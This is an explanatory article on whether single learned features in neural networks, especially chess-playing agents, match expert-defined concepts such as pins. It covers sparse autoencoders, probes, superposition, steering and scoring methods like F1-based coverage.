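# Single-feature recoverability as a test of whether an agent's features match expert concepts

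## What does it mean to recover an expert concept from one feature?

Single-feature recoverability is how well one number inside a neural network predicts a concept that human experts have defined. The phrase is a description, not an established term. It belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. A network that plays chess or steers a robot computes thousands of internal quantities before each action. Nobody designed these quantities. They result from training the network to act well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they represent, if they represent anything a person would recognise.

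An agent is a trained system that chooses actions. Chess agents are convenient to study because chess players already have a precise vocabulary to compare against. DeepMind's AlphaZero, one such agent, learned entirely by playing against itself, so any match between its internal quantities and that vocabulary cannot come from training on human games.

### One position, many numbers

In one chess position, with White to move, White has a king on g1, a rook on e1 and a pawn on d3. Black has a king on e8, a bishop on e5 and a pawn on d6. The bishop is between the white rook and the black king on the e-file. Chess players say that the rook pins the bishop. The rules forbid Black from moving the bishop because that would expose the king to capture.

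The pin affects what White should do. Taking the bishop with the rook is a poor trade, because the pawn on d6 takes back. Pushing the pawn from d3 to d4 is much better, because it attacks a bishop that cannot move, and White wins the bishop for a pawn at most. If the black king were on f8 instead, the bishop would not be pinned, and the same push would lose the pawn because the bishop could take it.

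When a network processes this position, each layer produces a list of numbers called the layer's activation. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies a small language model that learned chess from the written moves of 16 million human games and plays by predicting the next move. Each of its activations has 512 entries, called units or neurons. A feature is a single learned number that a researcher reads from the activation, either a unit or the output of a second network described below.

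An expert concept is a variable that specialists can define and label on each input without looking inside the network. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) treats a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, "Black's bishop is pinned" returns 1 if the bishop is pinned and 0 if it isn't, and a short program can label any number of positions this way. McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 such functions and took more from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine whose code contains formulas for concepts such as king safety.

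The last tool is the probe, a simple model that a researcher trains to predict an expert concept from a network's internal numbers, called activations, without changing the network. For each yes-or-no concept, McGrath and colleagues recorded AlphaZero's activations on about 50,000 to 100,000 positions and fitted the weighted sum of those activations that best separated "yes" from "no". They then scored the probe on positions not used in the fitting. One of their concepts was whether the side to move has a pawn pinned to its own king. A probe given only one feature can do little more than pick a cut-off and predict "pin" whenever the feature exceeds it.

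### Why researchers train dictionaries

Researchers usually can't read chess ideas directly from individual units, because units tend to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires (takes a high value) for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. A chess counterpart would be a unit that fires on pinned bishops, castled kings and doubled pawns.

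The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to draw. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. Storing extra features this way causes interference, because directions that are not at right angles overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. If features rarely occur together, the interference does little harm and the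 extra storage is worth it.

The same trade-off plausibly applies to a chess network with 512 coordinates and thousands of useful patterns, most of them absent from any given board, but this is an extrapolation. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They point out that units can have mixed responses even when there are no more features than units.

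Another reason not to rely on individual units is that some parts of a network, including the part that Karvonen and colleagues studied, contain no operation that singles out individual coordinates. A concept there may lie along any direction, so there is no reason to expect it to line up with one unit.

So researchers look for better directions, most often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a few active features drawn from a large set. Its encoder takes an activation and computes a value for every feature in the set, replacing negative values with zero. The result is a sparse code, a long list that is almost all zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per feature, each scaled by that feature's value:

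$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i(x)$ is the value of feature $i$, $d_i$ is that feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant offset. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the feature values. The second penalty pushes most feature values to zero.

The whole set of features is called the dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features for their 512-entry activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per word-sized piece of text, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals. The approximation sign in the formula matters because a test that uses only the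 dictionary's features will miss whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild.

This training makes no reference to chess. The hope is that some feature will be high when the black king is on e8 and zero when it is on f8, simply because the network's activations represent pins.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions, one of which makes a feature a property that humans can understand. Under that definition every feature is interpretable, so there is nothing to test. Barez and colleagues require a feature to have a causal effect on behaviour. A looser usage, in which a feature is just a learned number, leaves open whether humans can understand it and whether it affects behaviour.

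### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone announces that a chess network "represents pins". That could mean any of the following.

1. An observer can predict the pin from the layer's whole activation.
2. An observer can predict the pin from one feature.
3. That feature responds to pins and to nothing else.
4. The network's choice of move depends on that feature.

Each of these can be true while the next one down is false.

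An expert concept can be recoverable from a network's whole layer but not from any single feature. For example, a chess network might have one unit that fires when a white rook is on e1, another that fires when the black king is on e8, and a third that fires when exactly one piece, a black one, stands between those squares. Each unit also fires on many boards with no pin, but a probe that adds up all three and sets a high cut-off finds the e-file pin every time. The layer contains all the information needed to identify the pin, but the concentration of that information, meaning the degree to which it sits in one feature, is low.

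Karvonen and colleagues measured both quantities with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a detector catches most true cases and raises few false alarms. In the example, "the side to move could give check" is true because the rook can take the bishop. For this concept, a whole-layer probe scored 0.93 and the best single feature scored 0.54. For pins, the scores were 0.67 and 0.33, so even the whole-layer probe was mediocre. For "the side to move is in check", both scored 1.00.

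A feature can predict a concept well and still respond to something else, as long as its other responses fall below the cut-off used for prediction. Suppose a feature is near 8 whenever there is a pin, near 3 when a queen is under attack but there is no pin, and at 0 otherwise. A cut-off at 5 picks out the pins perfectly, but anyone who reads a value of 3 as a weak sort of pin will be wrong every time. The feature has full recoverability and poor selectivity. (In work on probes, "selectivity" can also mean the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones.) Karvonen and colleagues try cut-offs at various fractions of a feature's maximum, so their scoring can in principle reward a feature like this, although they found that low cut-offs, at a fifth of the maximum or less, usually worked best.

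Whether a feature seems selective also depends on which concepts the judge has in mind. One feature in their chess dictionaries fired for a knight on e2 or e7, which looks like two unrelated concepts. They tentatively read it as detecting a single concept from the point of view of the player to move, an enemy knight on the e-file one square from its own back rank.

Even if a feature fires for pins and only for pins, the network may not use it. The direct check is steering, which means setting a feature to a chosen value while the network runs and watching what changes. If the network still pushes the pawn to d4 when we set the pin feature to zero in the example position, it arrived at that move some other way, perhaps because later layers separately compute that the bishop has no legal moves. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing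 that no later step uses.

AlphaZero may represent a concept that can be recovered from a whole layer but that the network makes little use of. McGrath and colleagues could predict a Stockfish concept called imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, from AlphaZero's early layers. They could not predict it from the last layer before the outputs, and when they modelled AlphaZero's evaluation of positions as a combination of six Stockfish concepts, imbalance had a weight of about zero. This evidence is correlational, so it suggests that the network makes little use of imbalance without proving it. Interventions are needed to establish whether a concept affects behaviour through a particular feature, which is called mediation.

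The lower claims in the list don't guarantee the upper ones. A feature that responds to both pins and attacked queens could still cause the pawn push. A feature can also respond only to pins but miss most of them, so the direction of the comparison matters.

### Which way the prediction runs

If a feature fires only when a rook pins a bishop, an observer who sees it fire can be certain there is a pin. But the chance that it fires given a pin is low, because it misses other pins, such as a bishop pinning a knight. The observer therefore learns very little when it doesn't fire.

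Features of this kind are common. Karvonen and colleagues found many that fire for a specific arrangement, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. That feature fires only when there is a pawn on e4, but it does not fire on most boards that have one. They also show a feature they call a pin detector. They describe it as firing on moves that answer a diagonal check by creating a pin, which, read literally, excludes the bishop on e5.

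Single-feature recoverability starts from the feature's value and predicts the concept. One can also start from the concept and predict the feature's value, and the answer can come out very differently. Say a feature is 0 when there is no pin and anywhere from 1 to 9 when there is one, depending on how valuable the pinned piece is. From the feature, an observer can tell perfectly whether there is a pin. From the pin alone, an observer can say only that the feature lies somewhere between 1 and 9. (A straight-line fit between two single numbers explains the same share of variation in both directions. The asymmetry shows up once the observer uses a cut-off, or several features at once.)

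Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested how well concepts predict activations. They trained small networks to report two yes-or-no properties of a string of bits: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether four other bits added up to an odd number. The networks got both right every time on new inputs, but the easy property explained far more of the variation in the last internal layer. A concept can therefore be fully recoverable from a layer and still explain only a small part of the variation in its activations. So a low score in this direction is not evidence that the network failed to compute the concept, and it is little help in predicting the result of a test in the other direction.

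### The test and what it promises

Under the proposed test, a learned feature counts as interpretable if, across many inputs, its value alone is enough to predict a concept that experts defined without reference to the network.

Researchers can instead look at the boards that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature by eye. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) does this with examples it describes as cherry-picked, and finds features that "seemed to be linked" to piece safety or to rook threats. Fixing the concept in advance removes most of the freedom to choose a label that fits, because researchers can test whether the feature predicts the concept. But the scores then depend on which concepts the researchers thought to write down, as Karvonen and colleagues concede.

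The result matters if a feature that passes the test is more interpretable and more actionable. It would be more interpretable because a chess player can read it as "pin" without learning new vocabulary, and more actionable because someone who wants to monitor or change how the network handles pins has one number to watch or set. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) connected the same two ideas for a model's inputs in *The Need for Interpretable Features*. They argued that models are only as interpretable as their features, and that features useful to domain experts who take real-world actions deserve more attention. Inside a network, passing the test does not establish either claim. Reading a feature as "pin" is safe only if it responds to nothing else, and setting it is useful only if the moves depend on it.

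## Why would a one-to-one match make a feature easier to understand and act on?

The case for testing one feature at a time can't rest on accuracy. A probe that sees the whole layer usually predicts a concept at least as well as the best single feature does, as it did for pins. So the case has to rest on what a person can do with one number that they can't easily do with several hundred. It has four premises, all about a feature that matches an expert concept:

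1. A person who knows the concept can transfer its name to the feature.
2. Once they have the name, they can predict when the feature will fire on inputs they have not seen.
3. They can monitor the concept inside the agent by putting one threshold on one number.
4. They can change how the agent handles the concept by setting that one number.

The first two premises would make the feature more interpretable and the last two would make it more actionable.

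### Rotating two concepts by 45 degrees

A small example shows why the premises look attractive. Suppose a layer of a chess network stores only two concepts. Let $p$ be +1 when Black's bishop is pinned and −1 when it isn't, and let $q$ be +1 when White's queen is under attack and −1 when it isn't. Suppose each is true on half of all boards and that they are independent. (Real pins are much rarer, but these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) Network A has one feature equal to $p$ and another equal to $q$. Network B stores the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

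$$u = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{q-p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A feature's score is its R², the share of a concept's variation that the best straight-line fit on that feature explains. In network A, one feature predicts the pin with an R² of 1 and the other with an R² of 0. In network B, the correlation between $u$ and $p$ is $1/\sqrt{2}$, so $u$ has an R² of 0.5, as does $v$. But $p = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, so the two features together still predict the pin with an R² of 1. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$, the two single-feature scores are $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$, which add up to 1. The rotation spreads the information about the pin across both features without destroying any of it. A later layer can undo the rotation in its weights, so network B can play exactly the same moves as network A.

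A person would still find network B harder to work with. The feature $u$ is about 1.41 when both concepts are true, about −1.41 when neither is, and 0 when exactly one is, so no ordinary chess term describes it. A high threshold on $u$ misses half of the pins. A low threshold catches every pin, but a third of the positions it flags have no pin.

Editing the pin is also awkward in network B. Suppose the bishop is pinned and the queen is attacked, and we want later layers to treat the bishop as free but the queen as still attacked. In network A we flip one feature, but in network B we have to move $u$ from 1.41 to 0 and $v$ from 0 to 1.41. If we flip only $u$, later layers will also treat the queen as safe. If we set only $u$ to 0, $p$ and $q$ both become 0, which no real board produces.

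Two of the assumptions matter a lot. If the network stored the pin three times as strongly as the queen attack, each rotated feature would predict the pin with an R² of 0.9, so both would look like pin features even though neither isolates the pin. If the two concepts had a correlation of 0.8, $u$ would predict each of them with an R² of 0.9, so we couldn't use the score to choose between the two names.

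In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) rotated a real network, a version of the image classifier AlexNet trained to recognise places. They studied the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared them with regions that people had labelled for 1,197 visual concepts, such as "lamp" or "striped". A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap between the two regions was more than 4% of the area they covered together. The layer's interpretability score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

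Applying a random rotation to the layer cut this score by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. The rotated layer was just as good for classifying images, because the rest of the network could first undo the rotation. Bau and colleagues concluded that interpretability is distinct from discriminative power and that researchers have to measure it separately. The finding was also evidence against an earlier view that individual units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. It probably doesn't apply to layers like the one Karvonen and colleagues studied, whose individual units have no special status.

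The experiment shows that a network can lose its one-to-one matches and keep its abilities. It does not test whether people understand the rotated network less well, because Bau and colleagues defined interpretability as the number of matches. The four premises are claims that a match helps people, and they need separate evidence.

### Transferring a name

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the most careful account of the naming premise. It treats interpretability as communication with a particular person. A feature that matches the concept "intraepithelial" is therefore interpretable to a doctor but not to most patients, who can't use that concept.

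They then describe a sort of game. A person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, and a display showing the machine's features. Turning a knob changes that aspect of the input. If the person can work out which feature responds to which knob, they give the feature the knob's name. Marconato and colleagues call a representation aligned if each feature that is supposed to be interpretable can be written as

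$$m_j = \mu_j(g_{\pi(j)},\, n_j)$$

Here $m_j$ is the feature, $g_{\pi(j)}$ is the one concept assigned to it, $n_j$ is independent noise and $\mu_j$ is the rule that turns the concept into the feature. The feature must also not change when anything else changes while the assigned concept stays fixed, and it must on average move in only one direction as the concept increases.

The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, and Marconato and colleagues show that it isn't enough. Suppose a feature depends only on king safety but scrambles the order, so that very safe and very unsafe kings get neighbouring values. A flexible probe could recover king safety from this feature, but a person looking at a value of 0.4 wouldn't know what it meant or which way it would move if the king became safer. For a yes-or-no concept such as a pin, the second condition requires only that the feature's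 average value differ between the two answers.

Neither single-feature recoverability nor alignment guarantees the other. A feature that responds strongly to pins and weakly to attacked queens can predict pins perfectly, but it fails the first condition for alignment. Conversely, a feature that equals the concept plus a lot of random noise meets both conditions but predicts the concept badly.

A one-to-one match clearly reduces searching. Marconato and colleagues consider a person with $\ell$ independent yes-or-no concepts who wants to work out how the machine's features relate to them. If the features are not aligned with the concepts, this might take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples, or about a million for 20 concepts. If they are aligned, the number grows only in proportion to $\ell$, because it is enough to vary each feature once.

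The match doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. People communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and a feature only has to match the concept on the inputs that come up. Someone sorting apples doesn't care how a colour feature treats blue. An imperfect match is reasonable for explaining ordinary behaviour, but less so for safety monitoring, where the unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

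Bau and colleagues tested whether people accept the names that automatic matching produces. They showed raters 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and asked whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that raters had already found interpretable, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because the list of concepts had too few colours and textures to describe those units. So a matched concept can serve as a feature's name for people who already know the concept, provided the feature is selective and the list contains the right word.

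### Predicting when a feature will fire

The second premise is about people, so the best way to test it is to ask people to make predictions. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, did this in three online experiments with two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 participants, of whom 392 completed the study and passed the attention checks.

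In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature and nine contrasting images. They chose which of two new images also activated the feature strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. One group did trials only for individual units, and the other only for features from dictionaries learned with non-negative matrix factorisation. This method serves a similar purpose to a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative values in the directions or in the amount of each direction. Each experiment used about 80 units and, for each unit, a dictionary feature learned from the 300 images that activated the unit most.

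| Experiment | Network | Dictionary features | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Second, with matched contrast images | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Third, with matched contrast images | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

The matched images were meant to fix a flaw in the first experiment. If all the contrasting images showed monkeys, a participant could reject a monkey without noticing what the feature responded to. In the second and third experiments, Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from categories similar to those of the activating images, though they admit this only partly worked. They also checked that the networks' outputs were at least as sensitive to the dictionary features as to the units. Participants did better with dictionary features from deeper layers. The trend for units was weaker and not statistically significant.

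The second premise is plausible, but these results support only part of it, and indirectly. People predicted a feature's behaviour better when the feature isolated one visual pattern, although they were already right more than three-quarters of the time with plain units. But Colin and colleagues did not give participants names for the features or check the features against a list of expert concepts. A feature can respond to a pattern that people recognise on sight but that no specialist has labelled. A direct test would compare features that match an expert concept with equally coherent features that match none. Colin and colleagues did not make that comparison, and they studied image classifiers, which do not act.

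### What "actionable" means, and watching one number

Knowledge of a feature is actionable if it lets a person do something useful. That could mean at least four things, and a feature that helps with one may be useless for another.

- Monitoring means watching the feature and reacting when it crosses a threshold.
- Correcting means replacing a wrong value with the true one, for example when the network has missed a pin.
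- Steering differs from correcting in that the chosen value need not be true.
- Giving a person something to do means that the feature points to a change they can make outside the network, such as altering the training or the robot's surroundings.

The last sense is close to the one in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models* (Davoodi and Komeili, 2021), which aims to explain which quantities put an agent at risk. It calls a feature actionable if a person can imagine a sequence of actions that would change it in a fairly predictable way. The features are measurements of the agent's situation, not numbers inside a network. For a simulated two-legged robot about to fall on its face, the explanation pointed to the angle and speed of the front leg where it joins the body, and a person can think of ways to move a leg. Davoodi and Komeili regard the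 robot's vertical velocity as hardly actionable even though everyone knows what it means, so a familiar name isn't enough to make a feature actionable in this sense.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a fairly good example of one number being enough for monitoring. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about negotiation and conquest. They compared a training run in which the agent improved with one in which it stalled. To do this, they fed transcripts of the agent's games to a different language model and read that model's features with an existing sparse autoencoder, rather than looking at the agent's own activations.

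The two runs earned similar rewards until the ninth training step, but from the sixth, a classifier given 20 features could tell their transcripts apart fairly well. Most of its success came from a single feature, which Yan and colleagues linked to using the right command to end a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned to do this. But the researchers compared just two runs and knew how both had ended, and counting the commands in the transcripts might have given the same warning.

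A bigger problem for the monitoring premise is that a whole-layer probe also outputs one number. Anyone with enough labelled boards to establish that a feature matches "pin" can use the same boards to train a probe, put a threshold on its output and probably catch more pins. In the rotation example, the probe computes $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. So the premise is true of features that are accurate enough, but it isn't a reason to prefer them to probes for monitoring. A matching feature's advantage is that it came out of training without pin labels, whereas researchers fit a probe's direction to those labels. That makes the feature somewhat better evidence about how the network organises its information.

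### Agents built from named concepts

Correcting and steering are easiest to study in agents whose designers built the concepts in. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) presents "concept policy models" for a game of tag between two teams of robots. One team tries to reach a goal while the other defends it by tagging the attackers. During training, each defender's network had to predict five concepts that an expert had chosen: whether an opponent was in range, which strategy the attackers were using, which opponent to target, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent.

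In the "hard" version, the network had to choose its actions using only these concepts. In the "soft" version, it had the first three concepts and a set of unlabelled numbers that carried other information forward. At run time, a program that knew the concepts' true values could overwrite the network's mistakes.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the defenders in simulation and then ran them on real robots, two against two, for 20 episodes. The hard version won 83% of its games in simulation but only 25% on the real robots, where its estimates of position and orientation were badly off. Its win rate rose to 95% when the program corrected every concept at every step. The soft version went from 10% without corrections to 0% with them. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to its two missing concepts, position and orientation, which nobody could correct. The unlabelled numbers may also have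 contributed, and the real-robot experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In the hard version, correcting only position and orientation gave a win rate of 80%. Correcting range and target as well gave 60%, a drop that could be noise with so few episodes. Correcting everything except position and orientation gave 20%, slightly worse than making no corrections.

Steering the concepts also had the effects their names suggest. In simulation, forcing the "in range" concept to be true made defenders much more likely to try a tag, and forcing the strategy concept to "left" or "right" sent them to that side.

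This supports the premise about changing behaviour, but only for agents whose actions must pass through the named concepts. Even in those agents, a layer trained on concept labels can carry hidden information about other things. A pin feature found in an ordinary chess network is more like a concept in the soft version, because the rest of the activation also reaches later layers and can carry the old answer.

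Named concepts also helped researchers find a fault nobody had been looking for. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari video games. A SCoBot starts with the position and other properties of each object on the screen, which the researchers read from the game's memory. Simple formulas compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can follow step by step. The agents scored about as well as ordinary deep networks, or slightly better, on all nine games.

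In Pong, the player moves a paddle to meet a ball. The decision tree showed that a SCoBot chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, and the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible, the SCoBot's score fell to about the level of random play. The same happened to ordinary deep networks, although maps of the pixels that mattered to them had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. Removing the opponent from the list of objects the agent could use produced SCoBots that played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

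The fix was actionable because the researchers knew what to remove. To find the fault, they needed both the names and a decision tree that showed how the agent used each named quantity. Matching would have worked poorly in an ordinary network here, because the correlation was so high that a feature tracking the opponent's paddle would predict the ball's height with an R² of at least 0.98. An observer with "ball height" on their list would give the feature that name and wrongly conclude that the agent was watching the ball.

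The theory also doesn't guarantee that changing a matched feature will have the expected effect. In the name-transfer game, the person changes a concept and watches how the feature responds, but never changes the feature to see what the machine does. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a hot piece of metal, whose colour depends on its temperature. A machine might have one feature that tracks temperature and another that tracks colour, both perfectly aligned with those concepts but not connected inside the machine. Heating the metal changes both features, but setting the temperature feature by hand doesn't change the colour feature. Their definition also allows several features to match one concept, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. These duplicates don't interfere with naming, but someone who sets only the Celsius feature leaves the Fahrenheit feature at its old value.

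So the premise about change doesn't follow from a match. It holds in some agents because of how their designers built them, but it needs separate evidence in any other agent.

### Does it have to be one feature?

Marconato and colleagues also offer a weaker, block-level version of alignment. Each block of features must carry information about one block of concepts, but the features may mix the concepts within it, as long as the person can follow the mixing and reverse it. For example, a robot might store an object's position as a distance and an angle, while its operator thinks in terms of left-right and forward-back. The two stored numbers match the operator's two concepts only as a pair, which the operator can name "position".

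By this standard, network B in the rotation example might be acceptable, because $u$ and $v$ together contain only the pin and the queen attack. We would have to study chess players to know whether they could follow the mixture. Marconato and colleagues say that the concepts in a block should belong together, and that putting "nose shape" with "sky colour" would make naming much harder. They leave the question of what people can follow to user studies. The tag-playing robots already used a simple block, since their strategy concept took up three outputs, one for each strategy.

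In the Diplomacy experiments, Yan and colleagues had a language model describe what each feature responded to and then group features with similar descriptions. One group covered references to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, which became more common during training. Each feature or group was the basis for a hypothesis about how the agent's behaviour had changed. Three experts on Diplomacy-playing language models rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. For each hypothesis, they answered yes or no to whether it was easy to apply to new examples (interpretability) and whether it was worth exploring (helpfulness).

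| Source of the hypothesis | Interpretability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Single features | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Summaries by a language model | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Groups did better than single features on both questions, which counts against the idea that one feature is the natural unit of understanding. But the comparison used only three raters. An automatic score had also removed uninteresting features before the grouping, whereas the 20 single features were drawn at random from 200, so the filter may explain some of the gap. The ratings also concern descriptions of text that a second model had read, so they are weak evidence about whether grouping would help someone understand the agent's own activations.

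The ratings were also a poor guide to whether a hypothesis was useful. In a second study, 32 people saw pairs of short extracts, one from early in training and one from late, and tried to identify which was which, with and without a hypothesis. A hypothesis about agents dividing the map into "your area" and "my area" raised accuracy by 52 percentage points. One about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the extracts contained no foreign language. The experts had rated the language-model summaries highest, but only one of the hypotheses drawn from them improved accuracy.

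Yan and colleagues found one way to use the groups without access to any network's internals. They wrote ten of the grouped hypotheses into the instructions of an untrained agent, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report the difference as statistically significant, with ten games in each condition. However, the averages and spreads they give reproduce their test statistic only with 20 games in each condition, and with ten the result would be borderline.

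## How is recoverability from one feature measured?

The arguments about naming a feature and acting on it depend on being able to measure how well it matches a concept. Researchers have used many scores for this, and the choice of score can change the result. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, trained an image network in 36 configurations and ranked them with a range of published scores. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly, and some tended to put the configurations in opposite orders. One reason is that the scores measure different properties.

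### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any feature in a chess network matches "Black's bishop is pinned". A careful test has five steps.

1. Label a large number of positions with a program that checks for pins, and record the value of every feature on each position.
2. Split the positions into two sets, keeping positions from the same game together, because a pin often lasts for several moves.
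3. On the first set, fit a one-variable probe to each feature and choose the feature whose probe does best.
4. Score that probe on the second set.
5. Train a probe on the layer's whole activation, again using the first set, and score it on the second.

The split matters because the researcher is choosing from thousands of features. The feature that scores highest on the first set does so partly by luck, so its score there is too high. The whole-layer probe in step 5 helps explain a low score. If the probe fails too, the layer may not represent pins at all, or may represent them in a form that can't be recovered with a weighted sum. If it succeeds, the layer contains the information but no single feature holds enough of it.

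The researcher also has to choose a layer. One contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, thought it unfair to test every concept at the same layer. A network might represent a concept in a few features at one layer but spread it across many at the layer under test. A whole-layer probe can still pick it up there, so a bad choice of layer hurts the few-feature probe far more. The researcher can reasonably try several layers, as long as they choose among them using only the first set.

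### Scoring the best feature

Many scores start from a table with one row per feature and one column per concept, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Each entry $s_{ic}$ is a measure of how well feature $i$ alone predicts concept $c$. The simplest summary takes the best entry in each column and averages over the $K$ concepts:

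$$\text{Best} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} \max_i s_{ic}$$

For a concept with numerical values, such as king safety, $s_{ic}$ is usually R², which for one feature is just the squared correlation.

For yes-or-no concepts, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a logistic probe. This turns the feature's value $z_i$ into a probability by passing $wz_i + b$ through an S-shaped curve, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The score is the lowest average loss that any feature achieves:

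$$L_c = \min_{i,w,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\log\sigma(wz_i+b) + (1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 when the concept is true and 0 when it isn't. A loss of zero means the probe is always right and certain.

Gao and colleagues computed this loss for 61 classification tasks, using autoencoders they had trained on the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They fitted a probe to every feature, using its value from before the autoencoder sets the weaker features to zero, so the probes can use information that never reaches the sparse code. For the GPT-4 autoencoders, the loss fell during training, even though the training used no labels, and the best features did better than the best single coordinates of the activation. But Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and warn that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

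Sparse probing is a more general version of the same idea. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only $k$ features:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S_k} w_i f_i\Big)$$

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one way to choose the set $S_k$. The researcher trains a probe on all the features with a penalty on the total size of its weights, keeps the $k$ features with the largest weights, and trains a new probe on those alone. With $k=1$, this gives the same kind of probe that Gao and colleagues used, but it may use a different feature. If a dictionary contains two copies of a good pin feature, the first probe can split the weight between them, and a worse feature may get the largest weight. Fitting a probe to every feature separately avoids this problem.

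None of these scores measures concentration or selectivity. A feature can predict pins perfectly even if ten others predict them equally well, or if it also responds to attacked queens at values below the cut-off.

In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained a shared set of features for three networks: the image network DINO and the image and text halves of the model CLIP. They wanted each feature to mean the same thing in all three, but found a case where the loss moved in the opposite direction from this property. They measured the property by taking the 50 images that activated a feature most strongly in each network and comparing the images' labels, scoring 1 for identical labels and 0 for no overlap.

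The full method averaged 0.80 on this check, and a stripped-down version averaged 0.17. But when Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed the one-feature loss for 432 object labels, the stripped-down version had a lower loss on every network, with 0.52, 0.49 and 0.53 against 0.54, 0.56 and 0.54 for the full method. They caution that the loss assumes each labelled concept has its own isolated direction, and that a difference in loss doesn't necessarily reflect alignment, interpretability or general usefulness. They therefore use it mainly to compare methods under identical conditions.

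### How base rates distort F1

Karvonen and colleagues used a score called coverage to compare dictionaries trained on board-game networks. It is based on F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

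Coverage is the average, over concepts, of the best F1 that any feature reaches at any cut-off $t$:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_c \max_{i,t} F_1(i,t,c)$$

Like the other best-feature scores, coverage does not measure concentration or selectivity, although a feature loses precision if it responds above the cut-off to other things.

The trouble with F1 is that it depends heavily on how common the concept is. A feature that is always on has a recall of 1, because it is on in every true case, and its precision is $p$, the share of inputs on which the concept is true. Its F1 is therefore $2p/(1+p)$. This useless feature scores 0.67 for a concept that is true half the time and 0.02 for one that is true in 1% of cases. If a list contains equal numbers of both kinds of concept, the always-on feature has a coverage of 0.34.

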